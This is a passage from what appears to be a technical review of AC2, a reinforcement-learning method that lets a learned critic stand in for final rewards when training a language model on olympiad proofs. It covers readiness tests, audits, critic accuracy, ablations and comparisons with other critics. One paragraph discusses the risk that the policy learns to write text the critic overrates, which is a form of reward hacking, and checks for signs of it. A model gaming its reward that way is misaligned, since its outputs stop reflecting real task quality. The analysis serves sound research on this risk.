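### Letting the critic replace the reward

Unlike all these methods, Wen and colleagues' AC2 does not need the final reward of every answer. On problems where its critic has proved accurate, it sets λ = 0 and stops most answers before they are finished.

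AC2 stores up to 256 complete answers from earlier steps. At each step it takes 192 of them, cuts each at a random multiple of 10,000 tokens, and has the policy write 16 continuations from the cut. What happens next depends on whether the problem counts as ready:

- If it is not ready, the policy finishes all 16 continuations and a judge model grades them.
- If it is ready, each continuation stops after 10,000 new tokens and the critic estimates its value there. A continuation that ends sooner still goes to the judge.

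The advantage of each continuation is its score minus the average score of all 16. In a group of four with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the advantages would be +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the policy could learn from the continuations without finishing any of them. The critic then trains to predict the group's average score from the prefix. On ready problems, most of that target comes from the critic's own later estimates.

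A problem becomes ready when it passes three main tests:

1. The critic's average error over all prefixes from the last five steps is below 0.20.
2. Its latest error on this problem is below 0.18.
3. The policy has solved the problem at least once, with at least six of the judge's seven points.

The error is the gap between the critic's estimate for a prefix and the average score of its continuations. A critic that always answered 0 would pass the second test on a very hard problem, so AC2 also requires that the critic has given the problem an estimate above 0 at least once.

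A ready problem stays ready even if the critic later gets worse at it, so AC2 audits a quarter of the ready problems at each step by finishing all their continuations. This also gives the critic real outcomes to learn from.

The critic is the policy answering a different prompt, and it gives its score without reasoning first. When the policy has solved the problem before, the critic's prompt includes that proof as a reference, which is hidden from the policy when it attempts the problem again. No person has to write a solution, because the reference is the policy's own earlier work.

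### How accurate AC2's critic was

After 80 steps, Wen and colleagues took one prefix from each of 256 ready problems and generated 16 complete continuations of each prefix. The critic's estimate for a prefix differed from the average final score of its continuations by 0.211 on average. When the critic instead judged the 16 continuations 10,000 tokens later, the average of its estimates was off by 0.065. The later estimates are easier to make because less text remains to be written, and averaging 16 of them cancels some of the errors.

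The average error of 0.065 overstates the critic's accuracy. In 91 of the 256 groups, every continuation ended within 10,000 tokens, so the judge supplied all the scores and the error was zero by construction. In the other 165 groups, the average error was about 0.10.

The policy learns from differences within a group, and AC2 estimated these less accurately. In the same 165 groups, its advantages had a correlation of 0.39 with those calculated from the final scores. Even a perfect critic's correlation would be below 1, because each final score depends partly on chance. But some continuations had already finished, and both calculations used the same score for those, which would raise the correlation.

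Setting λ = 0 also replaces the reward with the critic's estimate, so the policy gains by writing text that the critic overrates. Using the critic as a baseline avoids this risk. There is no sign that the overrating got worse during training. The group averages were 0.11 too high at step 40, but 0.03 too low at step 80 and 0.04 too low at step 160. This is only rough evidence, because each check used different problems.

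### What AC2 gained and which parts mattered

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems. AC2 passed GRPO's peak of 18.50% with 2.5 times less compute for generating answers, because it needed 90 steps rather than GRPO's 120 and generated fewer tokens per step. A version of GRPO that started from stored prefixes but finished every answer needed far more compute than AC2 for similar scores, so the stored prefixes alone do not explain the gain.

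The table shows the effect of changing one part of AC2 at a time (scores in percent).

| Version | Highest reported score | Later decline |
|---|---|---|
| AC2 | 20.57 | – |
| No audits | 18.66 | – |
| Stored answers replaced only every ten steps | 17.90 | – |
| Only correct answers stored | 17.35 | 14.67 |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | 16.62 | 13.57 |

Shorter chunks give more precise credit in principle, but each one changes the value less. If a chunk changes the chance of success by 0.03, an error of 0.10 hides that change, and a score given in steps of 0.1 may not show it. This may be why 2,000-token chunks did worse, although that run also allowed cuts at every multiple of 2,000 tokens.

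Dropping the test for each problem also hurt performance. Without it, AC2 relied on the critic for every problem once the critic's overall error was low enough, and the score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A similar run that kept the test reached 15.33% by step 40, when only 18% of the sampled problems had passed it. However, the comparison is short, and the two runs started from different points.

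AC2 performed about as well when it used only one continuation per prefix, with the critic's estimate for the prefix as the baseline, so it does not depend on comparing continuations of the same text.

According to Wen and colleagues, the method's main limit is that it has to revisit problems. A problem can become ready only after the policy has finished answers to it and the program has measured the critic's error, so none would become ready if training used each problem only once. The run drew 192 fresh problems per step, enough to go through the training set about seven times in 200 steps.

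### Text output, reasoning or information

The critics in this section can be compared with GenAC's, which reasons in writing before it gives a score.

| Critic | Output | Written reasoning | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAC | Text | About 300 tokens | The policy's size and success rate |
| AC2 | Text | None | An earlier correct proof, if there is one |
| *Le Critique* | One number | None | The answer, or the other attempts with their rewards |
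| BPCO | One number | None | The answer, a solution or a rubric (optional) |
| POISE | One number | None | The policy's internal states |

AC2's critic works without written reasoning. Its accuracy may come from sharing the policy's weights, which lets it draw on the kind of internal information that POISE uses, or from often seeing a correct proof. Wen and colleagues did not compare it with a scalar critic under the same conditions, so their results do not show whether text output makes it accurate.

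The evidence that extra information helps is more direct, because several experiments changed only what the critic could see. Showing the critic the solved grid made a large difference on Sudoku, and the reference answer helped BPCO on its larger problem set. AC2's critic had a lower error at all four checkpoints tested when its prompt included a correct proof. But no AC2 run left out the proofs entirely, so their effect on the policy is unknown.

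Reasoning before scoring and access to extra information may partly replace each other, since both spare the critic from having to solve the problem in a single pass. Where an answer key exists, giving the critic the answer takes much less compute than having it reason, because a reference answer adds a few tokens to the critic's input, while GenAC's critic writes about 300 tokens for every segment. GenAC's mathematics problems already come with answer keys, but other tasks, such as programs checked by running tests, may not.

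A reference solution could also make the critic's reasoning more useful. If the policy's proof uses a different approach from the reference, the critic may need several steps to work out whether the two agree. *Le Critique* suggests having critics reason before giving a value, perhaps with tools that the policy lacks, but leaves this to future work. Training GenAC's critic with and without the reference answer, and with and without its written reasoning, would show how much each contributes.
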